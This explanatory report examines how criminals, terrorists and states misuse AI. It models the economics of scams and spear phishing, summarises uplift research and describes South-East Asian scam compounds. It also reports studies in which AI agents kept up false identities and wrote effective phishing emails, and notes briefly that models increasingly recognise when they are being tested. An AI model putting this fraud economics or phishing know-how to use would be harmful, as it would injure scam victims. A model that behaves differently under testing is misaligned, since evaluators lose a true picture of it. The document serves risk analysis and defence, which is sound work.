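# Misuse of AI by criminals, terrorists and states: what limits harmful acts and how AI changes those limits

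## What a harmful act requires, and where AI can help

People and organisations misuse artificial intelligence (AI) when they use it to cause harm intentionally. A fraudster who clones a daughter's voice to get money from her parents misuses AI, and so does a police force that uses a model to find dissidents in millions of private messages. A system that gives wrong medical advice does a different kind of harm, because nobody intended it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, makes the same distinction between malicious use and malfunction.

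Most of the concern is about general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, such as writing, coding, translating and planning. A program that searches software for weaknesses can help an engineer repair them or an intruder exploit them. Because such knowledge and tools are dual use, developers cannot easily leave out the harmful abilities. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) called AI dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is".

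When researchers discuss AI misuse, they usually have criminals, terrorists and states in mind. Criminals mostly want money. Terrorists use violence, or the threat of it, against the public for a political or religious end. States have intelligence services, police and armies, and can use AI against foreign governments or their own citizens. Some actors fit none of these groups neatly, such as the commercial spyware vendors and politically motivated individuals in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of abuse of the company's Claude models.

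Writers on AI misuse often narrow "states" to "rogue states", as Rowe did in *AI misuse report* when summarising the 2018 study for the security trade. American officials popularised the term in the 1990s for a few adversaries, including Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea. No treaty defines it, and the State Department replaced it with "states of concern" in 2000 before the next administration revived it. Critics object that it classifies governments by whose enemies they are rather than by what they do. It is also too narrow for this subject, since governments of many kinds spy on other countries' networks and watch their own citizens. Legality doesn't determine whether a state's act is misuse, because a government can make its own repression lawful.

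### What holds people back

Wanting to do harm is far commoner than doing it on any scale. Someone who sets out to do it needs most of the following:

- Intent strong enough to outlast the cost, the risk and any sympathy for the victims.
- Knowledge of what to do. Part of it is in books and on the internet, and part is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing.
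- Labour: hours of work, often skilled, to research targets, write messages or code, and sort through what comes back.
- Accomplices, if one person cannot do it all. They have to be competent and they have to keep quiet.
- Materials, which may be chemicals and laboratory equipment, or only a server and a stolen password.
- Delivery. An email reaches its victim for almost nothing, while a weapon has to travel.
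- A payoff. A thief must turn stolen data or funds into money that is safe to spend (cashing out), a terrorist wants attention or political effect, and a state may want secrets or obedience.
- Escape from detection, during the preparations and usually afterwards.

How much each requirement matters depends on the act. A suicide attacker doesn't need to escape but must avoid notice until the attack. A government that represses its own people has little to fear from the police, though it needs many officials willing to do the work. AI most directly affects knowledge and labour, which consist largely of information and computer work. It has less effect on materials and delivery because it can advise on obtaining or moving something, but a person or a machine still has to do it.

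AI can increase harm by making more people able to act, or by letting those already able do more. The difference may hardly matter to the public for a common crime like fraud, because a thousand fraudsters working five times as fast send as many messages as five thousand working at the old speed. It matters a great deal for an attack that could kill thousands, because one newly capable person may be enough to carry it out.

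Researchers disagree about whether AI mainly speeds up experts or equips novices. Bengio and colleagues describe this debate as unresolved for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic holds that sophisticated computer intrusions no longer require highly skilled attackers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage, and found that AI did not consistently favour either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers. Their result is weak evidence either way, because human experts supplied the estimates for only one of the nine models and the researchers used a language model to simulate experts for the rest.

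### Success as a chain of steps

A simple way to reason about these limits is to write expected harm as a product:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × severity

Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, use this formula for terrorism. They think AI help with planning will probably raise both the number of attempts and the success rate. They are less sure about severity, because the physical obstacles to carrying out an attack remain. Murray and colleagues split the number of attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes in a year.

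A serious attack is a chain of steps, and failure at any step ends it, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step. A hypothetical attack with five steps, whose chances of success are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, would succeed 0.15% of the time, or about once in 670 attempts.

| What AI changes | Chances at the five steps | Whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.15% |
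| First step becomes easy | 0.9, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.35% |
| First step becomes certain | 1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5% |
| Last step becomes certain | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1 | 0.3% |
| Every step improves by half | 0.15, 0.3, 0.45, 0.75, 0.75 | 1.14% |

Making the hardest step easy multiplies the overall chance of success by nine. Even perfecting it can raise that chance no more than tenfold, because the other four steps are unchanged. Perfecting a step that already works half the time can only double the overall chance, so the hardest step is the bottleneck, the one that most limits the whole undertaking. In the last row of the table, modest help with every step does almost as much as nearly solving the hardest one.

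Real steps are not independent. Murray and colleagues deal with this by asking experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one has succeeded. The product is then correct for the conditions under which the experts made their estimates, but it can be wrong once AI changes one of the steps. Suppose that the 10% who get through the first step unaided are the most able and have a 0.2 chance at the second, while everybody else would have a chance of only 0.05. If AI now gets 90% of people through the first step, most of those who reach the second are less able, and the average chance there falls to about 0.067. The whole chain then succeeds 0.45% of the time, which is a threefold gain rather than the ninefold gain we would calculate by leaving the second step's chance unchanged. That calculation can just as easily underestimate the gain, because a model that helps with one step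 will often help with the next.

The chain also assumes one route and one try for each step. If a step can be completed by either of two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, it succeeds 19% of the time. An intruder who can try a step ten times, with a 10% chance each time, gets through 65% of the time. But someone who must buy a rare material may get no second try, because a suspicious seller can report them. A low success rate therefore protects people much better against acts that are expensive or dangerous for the attacker to repeat.

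Multiplying the factors also means that if any one of them is zero, so is the harm. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave up multiplication for this reason in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a study of accounts that Anthropic had banned. They added the parts of their risk score instead, so that they could flag an account used to build working malware even when they knew of no victim. The score ranks what deserves attention and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

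### How much more one person can do

For people who can already carry out an attack, the limit is often working time. If AI takes over a share *f* of the hours that an operation needs, the person still has to supply the remaining 1 − *f*, so output per person rises at most

1 / (1 − *f*) times.

If AI does 80% of the work in an operation that used to take 100 hours, the operation takes 20 hours, and the same person can run five in the time one used to take. Computer engineers use the same arithmetic, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much a faster part can speed up a whole machine. The speedup rises steeply as AI's share of the work approaches 100%. It is twofold at 50%, tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. In a case that Bengio and colleagues cite, a developer put AI's share of the effort in an intrusion at 80–90%. If effort means hours, that share allows a speedup of at most five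 to ten times.

This is only an upper limit, because somebody has to instruct the AI system and correct its mistakes, and those hours reduce the saving. Other limits may also take effect first, such as the supply of victims, the means of collecting the money or police attention. In the models of Murray and colleagues, a rise in attempts per attacker was never the largest source of added risk, and the reasons behind the estimates included detection by law enforcement and a shortage of infrastructure. A gang may instead use the saving to do the same work with fewer people, which leaves fewer members who might inform on the others.

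### What researchers expected in 2018

Brundage and colleagues set out much of this reasoning before today's general-purpose models existed. Their report, by 26 authors, grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. They looked about five years ahead and defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) predicted that existing threats would grow because AI systems are efficient (cheaper or faster than a person at a given task) and scalable (more computing power or more copies get more of the task done). Cheaper attacks would bring in new attackers, let established ones attack more often, and make it worthwhile to attack people who had not been targets before. The main example was spear phishing, in which an attacker writes a deceptive message for one person. Attackers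 had been forced to choose between sending crude messages to millions and careful ones to a few, and AI would make it easier to send careful messages to many people. Attackers might not even need to speak the victim's language.

The report also predicted that AI could strengthen the intent to do harm, because someone who acts through a machine, unseen and at a distance, may fear arrest less and feel less pity. Its evidence for this was mixed, since it also noted that military drone operators, who kill from far away, often develop post-traumatic stress.

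Besides growth in old threats, they forecast new ones, such as the imitation of individual voices and attacks on AI systems themselves. They also forecast that attacks would become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. These forecasts applied only if defences failed to keep up. On computer intrusion, the evidence that Bengio and colleagues had gathered by December 2025 supported the forecast of growth more than the forecast of new threats, since AI had mostly sped up or enlarged known methods of attack. This agrees with Brundage's remark, quoted by Rowe, about abilities that are "subhuman but nevertheless much more scalable than human labour". An AI system that is worse at fraud than a skilled human can still do more damage because it can operate on a larger scale.

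### What counts as uplift

Uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with AI than with the other means open to them, in speed, scale, quality or chance of success. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting published definitions. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, count any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK's AI safety institute has tied the term to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvement from one version of a model to the next.

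The choice of baseline matters as much as the wording. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) compares AI's help with what a determined user could already do with public documents, search engines and ordinary software, while *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) assumes a baseline with little or no use of AI. If 10% of novices complete a task with no help, 30% with a search engine and 45% with a model, the model multiplies the success rate by 4.5 compared with no help and by 1.5 compared with a search engine. Similarly, a new model may add almost nothing to what a free one already offers, even if both add a lot to what a library offers.

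### Where the evidence comes from

Developers' threat reports describe what real offenders did, often in detail that no outsider could obtain. But each report covers only what one company caught on its own service and chose to publish. The reports miss people who evaded detection and everyone who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use without the developer's supervision. Anthropic says that its published cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones.

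Larger samples have a similar weakness. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to classify. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. They attribute the rise mainly to changes in offenders' behaviour, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The figures cannot separate the two explanations, and they don't measure how many attackers there are overall.

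Capability tests measure what a model can do, whether or not anyone has yet misused it. They are quick and repeatable, and they can give warning before a model's release. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes a programme that combines such tests with anonymised usage data and exercises in which experts play the criminal. According to Bengio and colleagues, a test score is too high if the model met the questions in training, and too low if the testers fail to draw out the model's full ability or if it gets stuck where a human partner could easily have helped. Models have also become better at recognising when they are being tested. Most tests cover a single skill, so each gives evidence about only one of the steps a harmful act requires.

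A controlled trial measures uplift directly. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system and compare the results, so that a difference between the groups can be attributed to the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns about control groups that use a model anyway, models that change during the study, and short artificial tasks. The most common problem is having too few participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 10% to 20%, a trial needs about 200 people in each group by the usual statistical standard, and about 330 by the stricter standard those guidelines set for new claims. The review in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* found that existing studies of harmful uplift were too small and often lacked proper controls. A small trial that finds no significant effect is therefore weak evidence that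 the AI provides no uplift.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends that such studies give up formal hypothesis tests and describe in detail how AI changes what people do. This approach suits research into which step AI makes easier, but it is less useful to a government that must decide how large a risk is. Even a good trial studies volunteers doing a harmless substitute task, who have neither a criminal's motive nor months of spare time.

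Criminal forums show what offenders buy, sell and complain about, including prices. But sellers there exaggerate, some of the goods are scams, and careful groups and state agencies do not discuss their work there. Official statistics come closest to counting actual harm, but they are published late and usually don't record which tool was used. A victim may never learn whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Many victims stay silent out of embarrassment, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and companies hide intrusions to protect their reputation. Murray and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for baseline figures, because attackers mostly reveal their successes and victims can report only the attacks they notice.

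The result is uneven knowledge, which the survey by Bengio and colleagues makes it possible to set out by field.

| Field | Measured fairly well | Measured badly |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and fake media | How often people take fakes for real | How common the crimes are and what they cost victims |
| Computer intrusion | Scores on set security tasks; the fact that attackers use AI | Whether AI has increased the number and severity of attacks |
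| Biological and chemical weapons | Knowledge and problem-solving on tests | Whether that help would get a novice to a working weapon |

It is hard to tell how much AI contributes to computer intrusions, because a rise in recorded attacks may reflect AI, better detection or something unrelated. Its effect on chemical and biological weapons is hard to study because researchers who tested the real task could break national security law or the treaties that ban these weapons, and governments classify much of what they know. Chemical weapons have been studied less than biological ones.

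## How cheaper attacks change who is worth attacking

In 2010 close to two billion people used the internet, many without basic security precautions, yet criminals harmed only a small fraction of them each year. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) argued that this was because an attack that takes work for each victim is seldom worth trying on an ordinary person, even if it would succeed. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to weaken that protection by lowering the cost of the work. How far it does so depends on how much a victim is worth, how rare victims are, and how much the criminal spends on people who don't pay.

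### Scalable and targeted attacks

The cost of a scalable attack hardly depends on how many people it reaches. Once a spammer has a list of addresses and machines to send from, doubling the number of messages adds very little to the cost. A targeted attack takes effort for each person, so doubling the number of targets doubles the cost.

Herley compared mass and targeted attacks using a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the spammer only broke even, the campaign also cost $2,800. For that money, an attacker who spent an hour on each target at the minimum wage could reach 386 people, so the spammer reached about 900,000 times as many. In an experiment that Herley cites, 16% of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72% for a tailored one, but that 4.5-fold improvement can't make up for the difference in reach.

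A targeted attacker therefore needs victims who are worth far more than average, and must be able to identify them in advance. Large companies meet both conditions. CSIS's *Who Pays?* (2026), from an American think tank, lists ransoms ranging from the $4.4 million that the fuel company Colonial Pipeline paid in 2021 to $19 million from a law firm in 2026. Weeks of skilled work cost little compared with such sums, so these firms were worth attacking long before AI made the work cheaper. The cost of targeted attacks has mainly protected people with ordinary savings. Florêncio and Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer who uses a dog's name as a password. An attacker who knows the name may occasionally get into an account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

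Language models can automate some of this personal effort. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) measured the cost of generating an email tailored to someone's public social media posts at $0.002 to $0.004. An hour at the minimum wage costs at least 1,800 times as much. The study concludes that large-scale attacks are now financially trivial, which is too strong for the cheapest kinds of spam. Each email in Herley's example earned $0.000008, so getting 4.5 times as many responses would have added less than $0.00003 per message, about a hundredth of what the tailoring costs. With that improvement, tailoring pays only if the generic version already earns around a tenth of a cent per message. The $0.002 to $0.004 also covers only the first email, and many frauds need a long conversation afterwards.

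### When it pays to approach everybody

Herley, in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), turned this reasoning into a simple model. An attacker faces *N* people. A share *d* of them are viable targets, meaning that an attack on them would actually bring in money. Each viable target yields a net gain *G*, and each attempt on anyone else costs *C*. Attacking everyone then returns

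*N* × [*d* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *C*].

This is positive when *dG* is greater than (1 − *d*)*C*. Collecting the terms in *d* gives *d*(*G* + *C*) > *C*, so attacking everyone pays only if

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

The size of the population drops out. More people make a profitable attack more profitable and an unprofitable one more ruinous.

Suppose one person in 1,000 would fall for a scam (*d* = 0.1%), each victim yields $2,000, and each failed attempt costs $20 in labor. Approaching 1,000 people brings in $2,000 from one victim and costs $19,980 for the other 999, a loss of $17,980. To break even, the scammer would need about one viable target in every 100 people. If AI cuts the cost of a failed attempt to $0.20, the 999 failures cost about $200, the same campaign earns about $1,800, and the scammer needs only about one viable target in every 10,000 people to break even.

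CivAI's *AI is Changing the Economics of Cybercrime* cites a study linked to the Harvard Kennedy School which found that AI can cut the cost of spear phishing by 90%. That would lower *C* from $20 to $2 and give the campaign a profit of $2. A smaller saving might still leave the campaign unprofitable.

Cheaper attempts also make poorer people worth approaching. If one target in 1,000 is viable, a scammer needs to gain $19,980 from each victim to break even when a failure costs $20, but only about $200 when it costs $0.20. Lower costs also make bad luck less dangerous for the scammer. Someone who approaches 1,000 people at these odds has a 37% chance of finding no victim, which would lose them $200 at the new cost instead of $20,000, a loss that would ruin many small criminals.

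But the gain can also fall. If competition and the cost of collecting the money reduce *G* to $100, the campaign again loses about $100, even with AI. Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* gives the example of bank fraud, where thieves could steal passwords by the million but could not recruit enough money mules to empty the accounts.

### Why scam stories are absurd

The 2012 model grew out of a puzzle about emails that promise a share of a hidden fortune. Herley found that 51% of the emails on a website that catalogues them named Nigeria as the source of the money, and 34% named another West African country. Most people laugh at such a message, and anyone who searches for it online will find warnings.

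Sending the email costs almost nothing, but when somebody replies, the scammer must spend hours persuading them. The scammer wastes the most time on people who seem interested for weeks and then become suspicious. An absurd story keeps most of these people from replying, so the scammer can spend that time on the most gullible.

The cost of a failed conversation can determine whether a scammer earns more from a plausible story or an absurd one. In a hypothetical campaign, a scammer sends a million emails and gains $2,000 from each victim. A plausible story draws 10,000 replies and 60 victims, while an absurd one draws 300 replies and 30 victims. If each failed conversation costs $20, the plausible story loses $78,800 and the absurd one earns $54,600. If it costs $0.20, the plausible story earns about $118,000 and the absurd one about $60,000.

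If AI can conduct the conversations, scammers have less reason to deter doubters with implausible stories. More people would pay, and the public would lose a familiar warning sign. Herley inferred the motive for deterring doubters from the model and the emails. He did not test it on scammers, who may copy scripts that worked for somebody else. Even if they do, they would still have an incentive to change their stories, because a scammer who tries a plausible one will find out whether it earns more.

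### Choosing whom to approach

Herley supposes that an attacker scores each person on clues such as occupation or address, and approaches only those above some threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of viable targets who score above it, and the false-positive rate is the share of everyone else who does. Lowering the threshold raises both. The attacker gains by lowering it until the next group of people would cost more in failed attacks than it would bring in.

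When viable targets are rare, that point comes early. Herley considered an attacker who can rank a viable target above a non-viable one 90% of the time, and whose gain from a success is nine times the cost of a failure. If one person in ten is viable, the most profitable strategy reaches 82% of the viable targets. If one in 100 is viable, it reaches 34%. So a tenfold drop in the share of viable targets cuts the number of victims 24-fold.

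These results are for the scam with one viable target in 1,000, using the same ranking ability and Herley's assumption that scores follow bell curves. The sums are per 1,000 people in the population and include no cost for ranking.

| Cost of a failure and gain from a victim | Approach everyone | Approach the best prospects | Viable targets reached by selecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 and $2,000 | loses $17,980 | earns about $420 | 36% |
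| $0.20 and $2,000 | earns about $1,800 | earns about $1,840 | 99% |
| $0.20 and $100 | loses about $100 | earns about $50 | 70% |

So careful selection could make even the expensive scam profitable, but the scammer left almost two thirds of the viable targets alone. Cheap attempts remove most of that protection, and the scammer approaches about 640 people in every 1,000 instead of about 15.

AI could also improve the ranking of targets. If the scammer could tell the two kinds of people apart 99% of the time, the expensive scam would reach 83% of viable targets and earn about $1,470. Herley doubted that criminals could reach that accuracy, because they would need many examples of past victims to learn from, and these are hard to find when victims are rare. General-purpose AI may ease this difficulty by supplying broad knowledge of people and documents that a thief would otherwise have to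 build up case by case. But a scammer who knows that someone is rich or lonely still doesn't know that they will pay.

### Tailoring the theft to each victim

An attacker who has broken into someone's computer still has to work out what that victim would pay for. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem using large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. It describes the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a weakness and building a way to exploit it. Because criminals bear that cost before they earn anything, they prefer to attack software with millions of users. They also treat all victims alike, for instance by using ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. The paper argues that AI would make it worthwhile to attack little-used software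 and to tailor attacks to each victim.

They tested models mostly on public material. In place of stolen mail, they used half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

| Material | What the models found | Cost of running them |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, for passwords | More than 600, against about 300 with a conventional tool | $60–100, against $1.50 |
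| Enron emails, for personal secrets | An employee's affair with a colleague | Several thousand dollars |
| 680 Enron audio recordings | Three conversations that incriminated the company | Up to $15 |
| One million images from the web | 12 that showed real financial information | About $10,000 |
| 200 little-used browser extensions | 19 real weaknesses, three of them serious | $270 |

The researchers found the affair by sorting the emails by employee, giving each employee's mail to a model and asking it to describe everyone the person wrote to. They didn't tell it to look for an affair. Conventional tools search for patterns such as card numbers and can't draw that kind of conclusion. They also work poorly in some languages. On a translated sample, the conventional tool found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, less than a tenth of its English result, while the model's results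 varied by about 6% between languages.

Most of these attacks would have been poor business in 2025, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledged. The image search cost more than $800 for each useful find. The browser extensions had fewer than 1,000 users each, and the researchers had to check by hand all 54 weaknesses the model reported. The Enron emails are also old, and people now email passwords less often. But prices were falling quickly. A small model found passwords more accurately than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. Mistakes matter little to this kind of criminal, because if 10% of attempts fail, takings fall by only about 10%.

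One premise of the study, that models are poor at finding unknown weaknesses in popular software, is out of date. In 2025 it implied that obscure programs would be at risk first. In *Beyond the Hype* (2026), a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl discuss fears that newer tools such as Mythos will find so many weaknesses that defenders are overwhelmed. They doubt that this would produce many more ransomware victims, because criminals already have more victims than they can handle. When the criminal group Cl0p stole data on over a thousand victims at once, it seemed to struggle with the number.

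Such groups have lacked the time, and often the English, to read what they steal. AI can help with that. According to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, a gang called FulcrumSec breaks into organisations by simple means and uses AI to search the stolen data for anything that will put pressure on the victim. The group claims 25 victims. Its use of AI is close to what Carlini and colleagues predicted, though it doesn't show that victims pay more as a result.

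### Competition and wary victims

All these calculations consider one attacker and assume that everyone else's behavior stays the same. If a scam becomes profitable, other criminals will copy it. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) compares phishing to fishing in open waters. Phishers can trick people out of only a limited amount of money, which takes time to replenish. Each theft also makes the victim more careful with what is left. New phishers keep joining until they earn no more per hour, on average, than they could elsewhere.

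Suppose phishers who together work *E* hours steal *E* × (100 − *E*) dollars, so each extra hour lowers what the other hours bring in. If an hour costs them $40, newcomers arrive until the average hour brings in only $40. At that point they work 60 hours in total and steal $2,400. If automation lowers the cost to $20 an hour, phishing rises to 80 hours, but the total stolen falls to $1,600.

The result depends on the starting cost. If an hour had initially cost $80, a fall to $40 would have raised the total from $1,600 to $2,400. Herley and Florêncio believed that mass phishing was already past its peak, since about two thirds of Americans had received such emails. Tailored fraud was too expensive to have reached that stage, so cheaper AI could raise losses for some time before competition brings them down. More convincing messages may also enlarge the pool by giving thieves access to money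 they could never get with crude ones. People who receive more fraudulent messages also trust genuine ones less, even when thieves earn nothing.

Posts by criminals give the competition argument some support. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that AI had made the most difference in activities that were already highly automated, such as manipulating search results and running fake social media accounts, and in some romance scams. Saturation and the models' safeguards seemed to be limiting growth. Their sources cover small-time offenders much better than organised gangs or states.

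Gangs with scarcer skills may face less competition. Murray and colleagues checked one of their models by estimating what members of a ransomware group would earn. A group of ten that made 200 attempts a year and succeeded in 6.4% of them would collect about $2.1 million in ransoms, leaving each member roughly $150,000 after costs. That is five times the salary they assumed for a cybersecurity professional in Russia. If the estimate is right, something is keeping newcomers out, and AI could lower that barrier.

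Estimates of total losses from cybercrime are still too uncertain to show AI's effect. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, put the yearly cost at about $500 billion, including some $100 billion spent on defence, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. AI could add 20%, or $100 billion a year, and the data wouldn't show it. Statistics also don't show whether criminals have moved towards tailored attacks. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) finds no reliable trend, because industry reports measure phishing in different ways, and notes that people still fall for crude messages. Lyne and MacColl would expect slow change, since criminals tend to keep a method until it stops paying.

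### Cheaper defence

Defenders can use AI too, but as attacks get cheaper, they must block a larger share of them to make attacking unprofitable. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) calculates this share. If an attempt costs *c* and a successful one brings in *b*, the defence must block more than 1 − *c*/*b* of attempts. When a successful attack brings in $2,000, that means blocking more than 99% of attempts if each costs $20, and more than 99.99% if each costs $0.20.

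Those figures make defence look harder than it is, because the formula assumes that every attack that gets past the defence succeeds. In the scam above, only one person in 1,000 would pay even with no defence. At $0.20 per failure, the scammer needs one success in 10,000 approaches to break even, so a filter that stops nine out of ten of the attempts that would have succeeded removes the profit. An imperfect filter can therefore protect the people whom cheaper attacks have put at risk.

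Herley also suggested decoys, fake targets who answer scammers and waste their time. Decoys work well when each conversation costs the scammer $20 of human labour. Against an automated scammer, each decoy does a hundredth of the damage, although defenders could automate the decoys too. Lukosiute and colleagues think AI's overall effect on cybercrime could be favourable, but they say the benefit of AI defences is uncertain for poorly funded public agencies and for organisations in developing countries.

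### Attackers who do not need a profit

Herley limited the argument to crime for money, as did Carlini and colleagues. A thief who fails with one person can move on to another, and stops when there is no more money to be made. Someone who wants to expose a particular politician cares about that one target and succeeds once the politician's private messages are public. This attacker doesn't need to turn the messages into money, and there is no market price that competitors can drive down.

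Budgets still limit how many people such attackers can target. A security service with $1 million for watching its critics could examine 50,000 people at $20 each, or five million at $0.20. The rarity of viable targets protects the public from thieves, but it offers little protection here because the service doesn't need to find anything of value on most of the people it examines.

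## Fraud and the labour of deceiving people

In many frauds, the largest cost per target is the labour of talking to the victim. Somebody has to find them, win their trust and answer their doubts, sometimes for months. Under the break-even model above, that cost limits the fraud to the most promising targets. Romance baiting is one of the most laborious kinds. A stranger courts or befriends the victim online, then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment.

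For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of the scam business in South-East Asia between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

### Who does each job

| Job | What it involves | Who does it |
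|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Setting up false profiles; judging who is rich, lonely and trusting enough to pursue | Low-level workers collect the details and the team decides |
| First contact | Sending "wrong number" texts and dating-app messages in bulk | Low-level workers |
| Building trust | Talking every day for weeks or months in a false identity | Low-level workers, from scripts |
| Asking for money | Showing the victim small early profits on a fake trading site, then pressing for larger sums | Senior specialists |
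| Follow-up | Inventing fees and technical errors when the victim tries to withdraw money | Senior specialists |

In one Myanmar operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on the first three jobs. The other 13% managed the business, took the victims' money, laundered it and ran the computers. Workers had to hand each victim over to a senior colleague once they had gained the victim's trust. Insiders said that the last stage is short but decisive, and that a clumsy request can waste weeks of preparation.

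After a scam ends, a second fraudster may contact the victim and offer to recover the lost money for a fee. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 10,516 complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre about such recovery scams.

The low-level work suits a language model because it is almost entirely text, and the compounds had already broken it into scripts and training courses so that people with no experience could do it. One Malaysian survivor recalled copying and pasting dialogue and using a personality test to learn how to manipulate people.

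### Forced labour in the scam compounds

The size of the workforce gives some idea of how much human effort these frauds have needed. *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (Mishra, 2026) summarises an investigation published by the UN human rights office in February 2026, which cites credible estimates that at least 300,000 people work in scam operations across South-East Asia. Satellite images place 74% of the region's compounds in the Mekong countries. By March 2025, trafficking victims had come from at least 66 countries. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) gives a later UN count of at least 80 countries and territories.

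Recruiters lure many of these people abroad with offers of ordinary jobs. Managers then take their passports and confine the workers behind barbed wire and armed guards, in compounds that can cover more than 500 acres. Survivors described rape, starvation, working days of up to 19 hours and the public torture of teams that performed badly. A man from Sri Lanka said guards kept him in water for hours after he missed his monthly targets.

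The UN office cites an estimate that the industry takes in more than $43.8 billion a year in the Mekong region. That would be about $146,000 a year for each of the 300,000 workers, although the revenue and workforce figures are both rough. A Thai survivor had to bring in $9,500 a day, more than twenty times that average, to escape fines, beatings or sale to another compound. Managers also charge captive workers for food and lodging, and some families have paid ransoms of tens of thousands of dollars. An AI system would have to compete with labour that costs the compounds very little and sometimes brings in extra money through these charges and ransoms.

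### A week with a human or an AI

Gressel and colleagues ran an experiment with volunteers from a university community to test whether a model could do the trust-building. They told participants that the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants did not know that one partner was a person and the other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Both partners followed a friendly, non-romantic plan the researchers had adapted from scammers' playbooks. Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished.

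On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% of participants and the human partners 18%. Participants also rated the agent higher on standard trust questionnaires, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, and one described it as "a very good listener". They sent it 70–80% of all their messages.

The evidence on trust is stronger than the evidence on obedience. In a group of 22, those percentages correspond to ten people and four people. By a standard test, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap this large is between 3% and 18%, depending on how many people installed both apps. The two partners also recommended different apps, one a puzzle and the other a productivity tool, which may have affected the outcome.

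The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. Real scammers have months of practice and may be beaten if they fail, so the study doesn't show that AI outperforms them. Agreeing to install a free app is also very different from handing over life savings. The researchers required participants to keep talking, whereas most strangers who receive a "wrong number" text never answer. The experiment does show that a 2025 model could keep up a false identity for a week with people who had no reason to suspect it.

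When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people reinterpret oddities once they know an AI was involved. But the result also suggests that there were clues to notice, and that a timely warning might help some victims.

### Trials of AI-written phishing

Spear phishing takes less conversation, because a single email may be enough. Most of the work goes into researching the recipient. Heiding and colleagues automated both the research and the writing in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They divided 101 volunteers into four groups and counted how many in each clicked a link.

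| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing email (control) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with a human checking | 56% |

The AI tool found accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets. The trial had about 25 people in each group, which is enough to show a clear difference between tailored and generic emails. It isn't enough to establish that the AI was as good as the experts, because a trial of this size could miss a true difference of 20 percentage points. The human check added almost nothing. That is bad news if it holds in a larger sample, because checking is the work that people would otherwise still have to do.

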